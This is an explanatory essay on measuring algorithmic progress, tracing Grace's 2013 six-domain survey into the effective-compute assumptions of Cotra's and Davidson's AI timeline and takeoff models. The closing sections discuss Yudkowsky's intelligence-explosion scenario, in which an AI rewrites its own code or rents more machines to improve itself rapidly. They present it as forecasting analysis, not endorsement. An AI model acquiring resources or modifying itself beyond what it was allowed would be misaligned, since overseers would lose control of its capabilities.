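# From the 2013 Survey of Algorithmic Progress to the Effective-Compute Assumptions of AI Timeline and Takeoff Models

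## Effective compute and how algorithmic progress is turned into a number

Algorithmic progress is the reduction over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance on a task, using the same hardware. For example, a new program might factor the same large number in half as many steps, or a new image classifier might match an older one's accuracy after a shorter training run. In 2013, the researcher Katja Grace compared the gains from better algorithms with those from faster and cheaper chips in six areas of computing, and concluded that the algorithmic gains were roughly 50% to 100% as large.

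The comparison matters to people who forecast the development of artificial intelligence from the growth of computing power, a method that is decades old. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg based their predictions on the number of operations the human brain performs each second. In 1988 Moravec forecast a date of 2010, which he moved to 2040 in 1999. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked instead how much computation it would take to train a machine with abilities comparable to the brain's. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI, included a separate term for algorithmic progress, which anyone using her framework had to estimate.

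### What timeline and takeoff models forecast

A timeline model forecasts the year in which AI will reach a stated level of capability. Cotra's level is a "transformative model", a single trained system that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. A 2022 guide by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, describes her model as having a demand side and a supply side. Demand is the computation needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Cotra's median estimates range from about 10^28 operations, based on the activity of one human brain from birth to age 32, to about 10^41, based on the activity of nervous systems over the whole of evolution. Supply is the computation that a project could afford in each later year. The forecast date is the year in which supply catches up with demand.

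Models trained in 2040, however, will not use the algorithms of 2020, so the demand estimate will become outdated unless the forecaster also specifies how fast algorithms improve.

A takeoff model forecasts how long AI will take to advance from one level of capability to another. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) starts from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends at AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find the change profitable and could make the necessary adjustments within a year. These thresholds describe what AI could do, so actual adoption may lag well behind.

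Davidson measures the distance between the two levels as the extra computation needed to train the more capable system with algorithms held fixed. His best guess is a factor of 10,000, but he considers factors as low as about 10 or as high as about 100 million plausible. Takeoff time is roughly this distance divided by speed, and algorithmic progress is part of the speed. Davidson's model also lets AI systems do a growing share of the research that improves AI, so he needs to know how much extra progress extra research produces (the parameter r). He estimates r by comparing past algorithmic progress with past research effort, so an error in the historical rate affects both the initial speed and the acceleration.

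One model can produce both kinds of forecast. Davidson's model gives dates as well as durations, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* follows a single simulated trajectory from the full automation of coding to superintelligence.

### Measuring progress on a fixed task

Researchers can compare an old algorithm with a new one in two ways. They can give both the same amount of computation and compare the results, but results are measured in different units in different fields, such as rating points in chess and percentage accuracy in image recognition. Or they can compare how much computation each algorithm needs to reach the same result. Timeline and takeoff models use this second, fixed-task measure because its unit is the same in every field and is also the unit used to measure hardware progress.

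The best-known measurement of this kind for neural networks comes from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which Cotra used as her main source. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduces her account of it. Hernandez and Brown took six leading image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, and recorded the operations used. The 2019 model needed about 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had. That is about five and a half halvings in seven years, or one about every 15 months. The curve they fitted to all six models gave a halving time of 16 months, meaning that the computation needed for a fixed result fell by half every 16 months.

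A halving time is specific to the task on which it was measured. The same retrospective notes that apparent rates of progress differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Nobody has yet trained a transformative model as Cotra defines it, let alone done so repeatedly with successive algorithms, so a forecaster who wants a halving time for such a model has to use one measured on a different task.

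### Effective compute and its growth rate

If a new algorithm needs half the computation to reach the same result, switching to it is equivalent to keeping the old algorithm and using twice as many chips. Effective compute is therefore defined as physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of current algorithms relative to those of a base year. Davidson uses 2020 as the base year and measures effective compute in "2020-FLOP", where FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. One 2020-FLOP is as useful as one operation run with 2020 algorithms. In the summary of his report published by Open Philanthropy, he gives the example of an operation with 2025 software that may be worth ten with 2020 software.

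For the largest training run at a given time, three quantities multiply together:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Spending is the amount of money spent on computation for the run. Computation per dollar is the number of operations each dollar buys, and its growth is hardware progress. A company that spends ten times as much on the same chips gets ten times the computation without any hardware progress. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, another timeline model, multiplies spending by computation per dollar to get "physical FLOP", which excludes algorithmic progress.

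Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to time gives the growth identity. Writing g for a continuous growth rate:

g(effective compute) = g(spending) + g(computation per dollar) + g(algorithmic efficiency)

Davidson illustrates effective compute with round numbers. If spending grows at 30 percent a year, computation per dollar at 40 percent and algorithmic efficiency at 40 percent, effective compute grows at 110 percent, or a little under half an order of magnitude a year. If AGI (artificial general intelligence, in his usage AI that can perform virtually all cognitive tasks) needs a million times as much effective compute as some weaker system, closing the gap takes ln(1,000,000)/1.1, or about 12.6 years. That falls to 11.3 years if algorithmic efficiency grows at 52 percent (a halving time of 16 months) and rises to 14.1 years if it grows at 28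 percent (a halving time of 30 months).

Each term can be split again by the same rule. Davidson divides spending on the largest run into worldwide spending on AI computation and the share of it that goes to that run. He guesses that once investors grasp the technology's potential, worldwide spending will grow at about 22 percent and the share at about 75 percent. That adds up to about 97 percent growth in spending on the largest run, but the share cannot rise forever, and once it stops, growth would fall to about 22 percent.

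Algorithmic progress can be counted as reducing the compute required or as increasing the compute available, and the forecast date is the same either way. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson describes Cotra's model with a chart in which the requirement falls as algorithms improve, while the compute used in the largest training runs rises. Davidson instead holds the requirement at its 2020 level and adds algorithmic progress to the rising line, which leaves the year in which the lines cross unchanged.

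The identity is true as arithmetic, but it assumes that the efficiency of algorithms is a single number, and that assumption can fail. It requires that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that later ideas only reduced that amount. If AGI were impossible without a particular idea, however much computation was used, that idea would have no finite multiplier. A more practical difficulty, described in a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, is that the efficiency gain from a new method may depend on the size of the training run. In one experiment that the essay describes, a modern transformer (the network design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The multiplier rose fourfold because of scale alone, without any new algorithm. The essay also attributes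 much of the measured gain to better training data. The algorithmic term therefore includes every performance gain that doesn't come from more spending or better chips, and a rate measured while training runs were growing quickly may not hold if they stop growing.

### Halving times, growth rates and yearly multiples

Forecasters state the same rate in several ways, and the differences are large enough to cause mistakes. Let h be the halving time in years. Then

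continuous growth rate: g = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.693 / h

yearly multiple: m = e^g = 2^(1/h)

A halving time of 16 months is 1.33 years, so g is 0.693/1.33, or 52 percent, and efficiency multiplies by about 1.7 each year. A halving time of 30 months is 2.5 years, so g is 28 percent and efficiency multiplies by about 1.3 each year. Because these gains compound, after ten years the faster rate has cut the computation needed for a fixed result by a factor of about 180, and the slower rate by a factor of 16.

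| Halving time | Continuous growth rate | Yearly multiple | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 104% | 2.83 | 2.2 |
| 16 months | 52% | 1.68 | 4.4 |
| 18 months | 46% | 1.59 | 5.0 |
| 30 months | 28% | 1.32 | 8.3 |
| 36 months | 23% | 1.26 | 10.0 |

Many recent writers prefer the yearly multiple. For instance, *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) restates a halving time of 8 to 9 months as 2.5 to 2.8 times a year, which agrees with the formula.

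Percentage growth rates are easy to misread because they can be continuous or annual. Davidson uses continuous rates because only they add up exactly. An ordinary annual percentage compares the end of a year with its beginning. The two are nearly equal below about 10 percent but differ substantially at the speeds common in AI, where a continuous rate of 52 percent is an annual increase of 68 percent. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts recent algorithmic progress at 200 percent a year, which is a tripling, or a continuous rate of 110 percent. Growth expressed as yearly multiples has to be multiplied. Using Epoch's figures, the same retrospective combines 3.6-fold yearly growth in physical computation with threefold growth in efficiency to get 10.7-fold growth in effective compute (the small discrepancy is rounding).

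### From a ratio to a halving time

Grace's conclusion is a ratio between two kinds of progress. The ratio has no unit of time, so a forecaster has to convert it into a rate to use it in a timeline model.

The ratio of algorithmic to hardware gains, q, is naturally stated in doublings. It is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles over some period, divided by the number of times hardware power doubles. If hardware improves a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, and algorithms improve 32-fold, or five doublings, then q is about 0.5. Dividing 32 by 1,000 would give about 0.03 and make the algorithmic gains look negligible, although they account for a third of all the doublings. Because a continuous growth rate is proportional to doublings per year, q also equals g(algorithmic efficiency) divided by g(hardware).

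The conversion takes one step. Hardware that doubles every T months completes 1/T doublings a month. Algorithms complete q times as many, or q/T, and so the time for one doubling of their efficiency, which is the same thing as one halving of the computation required, is

halving time = T / q

If hardware doubles every 18 months, a common reading of Moore's law, then a ratio of 1 gives a halving time of 18 months and a ratio of 0.5 gives 36 months.

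The range depends as much on the hardware doubling time, T, as on the ratio, q, and T has changed. In Davidson's data, computation per dollar grew 61 percent a year between 1970 and 2008, doubling about every 14 months, but only 23 percent a year between 2008 and 2018, doubling every 36 months. Applying the same ratio, from one half to one, gives algorithmic halving times of about 14 to 27 months at the earlier rate and 36 to 72 months at the later one. The defensible choice is the hardware rate from the years that produced the ratio, because algorithmic progress need not slow when hardware progress does. A forecaster who combines an old ratio with a current hardware trend assumes that the two kinds of progress move together, a causal claim that the ratio alone cannot support.

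Four documents link the survey's number to the forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* both date from 2013. Cotra's biological anchors report followed in 2020, and Davidson's takeoff model, which extends it, came out in 2023.

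## The 2013 survey and its half-to-equal ratio

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) gathered records of progress in satisfiability solving, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She was then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wanted to know how fast an AI might improve once it could work on its own algorithms. Grace called the survey "a collection of first glances". She took her figures from competition results, rating lists, lecture slides and other people's graphs, and did not rerun old programs on a common machine.

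Few of those records separate software from hardware. Where they don't, Grace estimated how much of the overall improvement faster machines would have produced and credited the rest to software. Any error in the hardware estimate therefore causes an opposite error in the estimate for algorithms. Only chess, Go and physics simulation could be split this way, and the half-to-equal ratio is based mainly on them.

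### Chess, Go and physics simulation

Chess rating lists use the Elo system, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a match. A player rated 100 points higher should score about 64 percent. The best chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades. To divide that gain between software and hardware, Grace needed to know how many Elo points a doubling of computing speed adds, and her sources gave different figures.

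Levy and Newborn, in a 1991 book on computer chess, estimated that a program must run six times as fast to search one level deeper in the tree of possible moves. They also described 1970s experiments in which versions of the program Belle played each other and gained about 200 rating points for each extra level. A sixfold increase in speed is about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 77 points. That value held only for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, and stronger programs gained less.

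Evidence from 2008 suggested a much lower figure. The Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its tests to machines with processors twice as fast, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and ratings rose by 120 points on average. Grace subtracted the usual gains from extra cores and 64-bit software, which left between 0 and 30 points for the doubling of processor speed. Chess forums estimated that a doubling was worth 60 points.

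These values lead to very different splits. If hardware doubles every 18 months, a program that gains 50 points a year gains 75 points in the time hardware takes to double. If each doubling contributed 77 points, hardware would explain all of that gain. Grace found that implausible, since Rybka, a leading chess program, had gained about 200 points between two of its versions on equivalent hardware. At 60 points per doubling, software would account for a fifth of the gain, and at 30 points, three fifths. An even split requires about 38 points, which is well inside the range, as are many other values. Grace called the estimates "very noisy" and wrote only that they were consistent with hardware being responsible for about half of the progress.

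Later measurements have not narrowed the range much. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling, and differences in computing power explained 88 percent of the variation in strength. The other 12 percent covers everything else, including algorithms, but algorithms and hardware improved over the same decades, and a regression on computing power alone counts any software gain that rose in step with computing power as a hardware gain.

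*Measuring hardware overhang* estimates the software gain more directly, by slowing down a modern chess program. Stockfish 8 still matched the rating of former world champion Garry Kasparov when it ran at the speed of a typical mid-1990s desktop computer. IBM had needed a supercomputer to beat him. The software gain was equivalent to at most two or three orders of magnitude more computation.

For Go, Grace found progress of about one stone a year over three decades. A stone is a unit of handicap, which the weaker player receives as extra stones placed on the board before the game starts. Some of her data came from the Ing Challenges, in which the year's best program played strong teenagers for prize money. The handicap a program needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but did not fall at all over another three years. Zen19, a leading program that played people online between 2009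 and 2013, improved by nearly one rank a year.

Grace estimated hardware's contribution from experiments in which researchers gave the same Go program more computation per move. Each doubling added roughly 100 Elo points, and the gain shrank as the program got stronger. Grace judged this "consistent with accounting for around half of all progress", but the trend is in stones and the experiments are in Elo points, and she gave no conversion between them. With hardware doubling every 18 months, 100 points per doubling is about 67 points a year, which is half the total only if a stone is worth about 133 points. The experiments also used programs from around 2008 to 2011, while the trend covers thirty years of quite different programs.

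The physics result comes from a graph that Keyes and colleagues published in 2004, in a report arguing for large-scale scientific simulation. It plots the effective speed of magnetic fusion simulations, and improvements other than hardware account for about as much of the rise as hardware does. Grace noted that the graph came with little explanation and that its makers had a reason to choose examples that show progress. The 2004 report also says that between 1970 and 1995, faster computers sped up simulations of magnetic materials a thousandfold, and better algorithms sped them up another ten-million-fold. That is about 10 doublings from hardware and 23 from algorithms, a ratio of 2.3.

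### Why "half of all progress" means a ratio of one

Grace described her results in two ways that are easy to confuse. For chess, Go and physics she gave a share of total progress, about half. In her headline she gave algorithmic gains as a percentage of hardware gains, 50 to 100 percent. With q again standing for the ratio of algorithmic to hardware gains, the share of the total that belongs to algorithms is

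share = q / (1 + q)

A share of one half therefore means q is 1, and a q of 0.5 means a share of one third. Reading "half of all progress" as a ratio of 0.5 would make the halving time twice as long as the evidence implies.

This also puts all three domains at the top of Grace's range. She concluded that the evidence points to algorithms and hardware "contributing roughly equally". She did not explain the lower end, 50 percent, or derive it from any particular domain. It may allow for noise, or for the chance that the problems she looked at were unusually fast-moving. Before making their own measurements in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown reviewed the survey and concluded that most of its estimates "require substantial amounts of judgment".

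A split of Elo points also differs somewhat from a split of speed gains, because Elo points add while speed gains multiply. According to *big problems with big iron* (2011), the total speedup is the speedup from machines times the speedup from algorithms. The two splits agree if every doubling of speed is worth the same number of points, because a software gain can then be converted into doublings at a fixed rate. If that rate is 40 points per doubling, a program that gained 400 points from hardware and 400 from software has had the equivalent of ten doublings from each.

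Both games depart from this, since each further doubling adds fewer points. Suppose instead that a doubling adds 80 points to a weak program and 40 to a strong one. Five hardware doublings raise a weak program by 400 points, and better software then raises it by another 400. The two gains are equal in Elo, but matching the second with hardware alone would have taken ten more doublings, so the ratio of software to hardware gains in doublings is 2. An even split in Elo can therefore understate how much algorithms contributed in doublings, the unit that timeline models use.

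The answer also depends on which program one speeds up or slows down. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that the advantage of modern chess software shrinks on very old machines, which are too slow for any program to do much. Some software progress may therefore be adaptation to faster computers. The online post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* offers a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for an experiment to measure this share.

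### Integer programming and satisfiability

Elsewhere in the survey, Grace gives results in units of time, which convert directly into halving times. The fastest progress was in mixed integer programming, which means finding the cheapest plan that meets a set of linear constraints when some of the decisions must be whole numbers, such as how many factories to open. Grace took her figures from a 2010 lecture by Robert Bixby, a developer of commercial solvers. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes the same test. Bixby ran twelve successive versions of the solver CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on identical machines and 1,892 real-world problems (Grace gives 1,852). For each pair of consecutive versions, he averaged the ratios of their solving times, then multiplied the averages together. By this measure, the last version was more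 than 29,000 times as fast as the first.

That is nearly 15 doublings in 16 years, or one every 13 months, which Grace rounded to a doubling each year. Because the machines were identical, she did not have to estimate and subtract the contribution of hardware, so this is probably the cleanest measurement in the survey. Hernandez and Brown pointed out, however, that Bixby was chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company, and had an incentive to find rapid progress. They also noted that he stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, which makes the older versions look faster than they were and the total speedup an underestimate. Progress was also uneven. The largest step, a tenfold speedup in 1998, came when the developers set out to implement about thirty years of published theory that commercial solvers had ignored, so the average rate partly reflects how fast one company worked through that backlog.

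A rate of algorithmic progress measured on fixed hardware must be compared with hardware progress to give a ratio, and the ratio depends heavily on the hardware series chosen. Hernandez and Brown extended Bixby's series to 21 years, again with a doubling every 13 months, and compared it with a 1,500-fold gain from Moore's law over the same period. That is about 19 doublings against 10.5, a ratio of 1.8. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) gives a similar software gain, 580,000-fold between 1991 and 2013, but compares it with a 320,000-fold gain in hardware between 1993 and 2013. Those figures are 19 and 18 doublings, a ratio of about 1, and the difference between the two ratios comes almost entirely from the hardware figures.

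For linear programming, the simpler problem in which every quantity may be a fraction, Bixby reported that between 1988 and 2004 better algorithms gave a 3,300-fold speedup and faster machines a 1,600-fold speedup. Algorithms therefore contributed 1.1 times as many doublings as hardware. He wrote that the standard algorithms essentially stopped improving after 2004.

Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Solver developers hold regular competitions, and the organisers publish how long each solver took on each problem. Grace analysed 190,074 timings from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 competitions. For the 189 industrial and handwritten problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions and that at least one solver finished, she divided the best time in the later competition by the best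 time in the earlier one. The average ratio was 0.65, a reduction of 35 percent over two years, or 19 percent a year. Solving times fell faster for hard problems than for easy ones, by 24 percent a year for those that first took more than 100 seconds and 9 percent for those that first took less than one second.

The competitions also include random problems. The organisers draw new ones each time from the same distributions, so developers cannot tune their solvers to known examples. Grace compared 25 types of random problem at the 25th and 75th percentiles of solving time and found annual reductions of 12 and 29 percent.

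If the time needed falls by a fraction x each year, the halving time is ln 2 / −ln(1 − x). For a 19 percent reduction, that is 0.693/0.211, or 3.3 years. If speed instead rises by a fraction x each year, the denominator is ln(1 + x).

| Measurement | Rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Integer programming, 1991–2007 | speed doubles each year | about 12 months |
| Linear programming, 1988–2004 | 3,300-fold in 16 years | about 16 months |
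| Satisfiability, random problems, 75th percentile | 29% less time a year | 2.0 years |
| Satisfiability, repeated industrial and handcrafted problems | 19% less time a year | 3.3 years |
| Satisfiability, random problems, 25th percentile | 12% less time a year | 5.4 years |
| Satisfiability, upper figure in Grace's summary | speed rises 15% a year | 5.0 years |
| Satisfiability, lower figure in Grace's summary | speed rises 5% a year | 14 years |

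The slowest figure is about fourteen times the fastest. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later summarized the survey's rates as halving times of 13 to 36 months, a range that excludes the slower satisfiability results.

Part of the gap between integer programming and satisfiability comes from how the two analysts averaged their data. Bixby used the geometric mean of his time ratios. Grace used the arithmetic mean, which is never lower and so shows less progress on the same data. She found that her ratios were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, apart from a small tail of problems that got slower. For ratios spread exactly evenly, the arithmetic mean is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.37. Over two years, the arithmetic mean gives a halving time of 24 months and the geometric mean gives about 17. Grace also warned that her method gives too much weight to problems that happened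 to be solved unusually quickly in the earlier year, and therefore understates progress.

The summary at the front of the survey gives a still lower rate. It says that solver performance rose 5 to 15 percent a year, and the conclusion says that times fell by around ten percent. Of the three overall rates in the survey's tables (12, 19 and 29 percent), only the lowest falls inside that range, and Grace did not reconcile them. The closest match is the interval from 2007 to 2009, when the organisers kept the same hardware. Repeated problems then took 13 percent less time each year, and random problems at the 25th percentile took 6 percent less. Between 2009 and 2011, on newer machines, the corresponding figures were 36 and 31 percent. Grace may have based the summary on the earlier interval because it isolates software, although the 75th percentile of random problems improved by 23 percent a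 year even then. Or the summary may predate the final tables, since the same 5 to 15 percent appears in MIRI's release post, *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released*, from August 2013, and Grace last revised the survey that December. A forecaster would get a halving time of 5 to 14 years from the summary's satisfiability rate, but 3.3 years from the main table's.

None of this gives a ratio for satisfiability, but a later experiment does. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer and solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer, allowing each solver 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The old solvers finished 76, 71 and 93 problems, and the new solvers finished 106, 98 and 77. Twenty years of algorithms were thus worth about as much as twenty years of hardware, or slightly more, and the comparison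 is direct, with no conversion between units. But the design probably favours software, because the solvers used a single processor core, which leaves out much of what hardware gained over the period, and the problems came from a set that developers had long used to tune modern solvers.

### Factoring and machine learning

Records for factoring large numbers rose from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, a gain of 5.5 digits a year. But record attempts have no time limit, and the computing time behind the records grew about ten-thousandfold after 1990. To separate algorithmic progress from this added effort, Grace needed a baseline for how fast the computation required should rise with each added digit. She could not find a reasonable one, so she left the split unclear.

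For machine learning, Grace reported mostly accuracy. The best programs for parsing sentences scored between 60 and 77 percent in 1989, 90 percent in 1992 and 93.2 percent in 2008. She found similar flattening in speech transcription, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis told her colleague Chris Hallquist that returns in language processing were steadily diminishing. But a gain in accuracy doesn't convert to a fixed amount of computation, and Grace observed that whether progress appears to slow depends on the measure. One more percentage point of accuracy may improve a translation program's usefulness far more at 90 percent than at 30 percent.

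The survey therefore has no halving time or ratio for machine learning, the field closest to what AI forecasters want to predict. It does include an early account of AlexNet, the program Hernandez and Brown later used as the baseline for their efficiency measurements, which yielded a halving time. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote to Hallquist in 2013 about the "smashing victory" of Geoffrey Hinton's team, which had entered AlexNet in an image-recognition contest the previous October. Its error rate was 15 percent, against 25 percent for everyone else. LeCun credited the result largely to a very efficient implementation of an already well-established method on graphics processors. By his account, hardware and software had advanced together, and an accuracy score can't show how much each contributed.

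### How general the ratio is

Grace expected her sample to be biased because people write about algorithms that are improving quickly and create benchmarks for problems on which they expect progress. She advised readers to treat many of the estimates as "optimistic rather than representative", and to trust competitions, which fix their problems in advance, over retrospective accounts. For example, João Marques-Silva, a satisfiability researcher, chose a handful of problems to illustrate how fast solvers were improving. One took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, while the typical gain over two years in the competitions was about a third.

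Even an unbiased sample of benchmarks might mislead, because developers work towards what they can measure. Grace gave the example of speech recognition, where it is easy to test a program on one kind of recording but much harder to measure how widely it works across the situations where people might want to use it. She thought progress on well-defined measures would tend to overestimate the progress people care about.

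The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had already made a much bolder claim in 2010, writing that in many areas the gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded even the dramatic performance gains due to increased processor speed". Its evidence, which Sherry and Thompson quote in full in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, was a production-planning problem supplied by the mathematician Martin Grötschel. Solving it would have taken 82 years in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000. Measured in doublings, the gain was 15.4 from algorithms and 10 from processors, a ratio of about 1.5. That is above Grace's range but well below what "vastly" suggests. Grace included the same problem in her survey and remarked that Grötschel had very likely chosen it to show large speedups.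 Edward Lazowska, a computer scientist quoted in the Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011), defended the wider claim. He acknowledged that progress is harder to measure outside numerical tasks, but pointed to recent advances in speech recognition and computer vision.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) tried to replace such examples with a systematic sample. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to assemble 113 families of algorithms, each made up of different methods for the same problem, and calculated how far the number of steps had fallen since the first method. About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. For inputs of a thousand items, the median family improved by 6 percent a year and only 18 percent of families improved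 faster than hardware; for a billion items, the figures were 28 percent and 43 percent. The median halving time is therefore about 12 years for small problems and under 3 for very large ones, so no single ratio describes the field. The study counts only improvements in the worst case, however, so it is not a straightforward correction of Grace's. Sherry and Thompson score a move from one exponential-time method to another as no improvement. Solvers for satisfiability and integer programming still take exponential time in the worst case, so Bixby's 29,000-fold speedup would not count.

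The ratio nevertheless stayed in use. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the range of 50 to 100 percent "with low confidence" and adds that the group had not recently examined the topic carefully. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarizes earlier work, including the satisfiability experiment by Fichte and colleagues, as showing algorithmic gains "on par with" those from hardware.

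Grace also had very little information about the research effort behind the gains. Ideally, she wrote, one would know how much improvement comes from a year of an intelligent person's time. But even when a chess program has a single author, it is hard to tell how many hours that person spent on it or how many of the ideas came from others. Robert Houdart, who wrote Houdini, then the top-rated program, credited much of its strength to open-source rivals. Grace therefore collected data on outputs and assumed that inputs stay roughly stable over a few years. That assumption probably failed for face recognition, one of the fields she covered. Error rates fell quickly during the 2000s, but the US Department of Defense doubled its yearly spending on biometrics between 2007 and 2011, from $377 million to $770 million. Without a record of effort, one cannot tell whether a steady rate of progress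 came from a constant number of researchers or a growing one.

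## What intelligence-explosion writing wanted from the ratio

MIRI wanted the survey's data for a debate that the statistician I. J. Good had opened in 1965. He argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better successor. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the argument as a question about investment and asked what return a mind gets from working to improve its own design, a process he called cognitive reinvestment. The return could be more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

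MIRI announced Yudkowsky's paper on 29 April 2013, in *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released*. Grace's survey followed in August, and MIRI wrote then that it had collected the data to shed light on the problem Yudkowsky had posed. But work on the two overlapped. Yudkowsky thanked Grace for research assistance, and by early June the economist Robin Hanson had seen a draft of the survey on a mailing list for technical discussion of Yudkowsky's paper. Yudkowsky's reference list does not include the survey, even in the revision of September 2013, so his claims about algorithms rest on other evidence.

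An older overview, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, was available as a preprint by the end of March 2012, according to Muehlhauser's post *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*. Yudkowsky recommended it as a compact summary of the arguments, but wrote that nobody had yet formally modelled smarter minds producing still smarter ones. Grace cited both works for the idea that software minds could improve as quickly as their algorithms, but neither gave the number she was looking for.

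### The return on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky illustrated his question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reactor's behaviour depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

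That pace was slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth therefore depends on how long each round of reinvestment takes as well as on how much it returns.

Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities for AI. In the first, k is below 1 because each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so an AI that tries to improve itself soon stops making progress. In the second, k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth that is already exponential. In the third, k is well above 1 and reinvestment is quick, because an AI can rewrite its own code or rent more machines without waiting for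 new chip factories. He thought the third most likely. His main evidence was human evolution, in which he saw no sign that each improvement in the brain had taken much longer than the one before.

### Algorithms and hardware in Yudkowsky's paper

Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter more than hardware, and took one of his examples from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, was rated around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. Deep Rybka 3, a later program, was rated 3,202 on a processor that ran at 2.4 billion. The newer program was about 500 points stronger with a fifth of the computing power. At the 30 to 77 points per doubling that Grace's sources suggested, this is equivalent to 9 to 19 doublings of efficiency. Yudkowsky did not make this conversion or work out a rate.

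He also wrote that in any field where computers are visibly becoming more capable, one is usually better off with modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer than with ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one. In other words, q, the ratio of algorithmic to hardware gains, is usually greater than 1. Grace's range of 0.5 to 1 would have weakened this claim if he had used it. He added that algorithms had contributed more than hardware in chess even though enthusiasts put far less effort into them than Intel put into chips. This point concerns returns to research effort, which a ratio of outputs cannot measure.

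None of these statements includes a yearly rate. The doubling times Yudkowsky quoted, from twelve months to three years, are for computing hardware.

The balance between algorithms and hardware did matter to him for the practical question of how to keep projects that took care over an AI's goals ahead of projects that did not. If algorithms give the larger advantage, he wrote, the careful projects most need the smartest researchers, whereas if hardware does, they need access to computing power.

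But Yudkowsky saw no use for such figures in predicting when AI would arrive. Moravec calculated in 1988 that matching the human brain would take about a hundred trillion operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed by 2008, earlier than Moravec had predicted, and human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky called forecasts based on Moore's law "entirely pointless" because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of hardware can do, so there is no fixed threshold to cross. The later timeline models also treat the threshold as moving, but they assume that forecasters can estimate how fast it moves, an assumption Yudkowsky did not make.

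### From a doubling time to the length of an explosion

Grace wrote in her introduction that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in half a year to five years, an intelligence explosion might also take half a year to five years. This inference uses a doubling time and does not depend on the half-to-equal ratio. It requires several premises, most of which she left unstated.

The argument first assumes that an AI gets smarter as fast as its algorithms get better. In most of the survey, however, "twice as good" refers to computation saved, not intelligence. For a chess program, doubling efficiency is a useful but modest gain. Grace suggested that to predict whether self-improvement would accelerate, one should probably measure its output in the same units as its input. Efficiency meets that standard if the input is computing power, because a more efficient AI can do more research on the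 same machines.

The algorithms behind intelligence would also have to improve about as fast as the ones Grace surveyed. Her doubling times run from about one to 14 years, so her range of half a year to five years is an illustration rather than a result. She also didn't choose her fields for their resemblance to general intelligence. In the online discussion of her survey, one commenter thought she had chosen them mainly for how easily she could get data, "so as to start under the streetlight".

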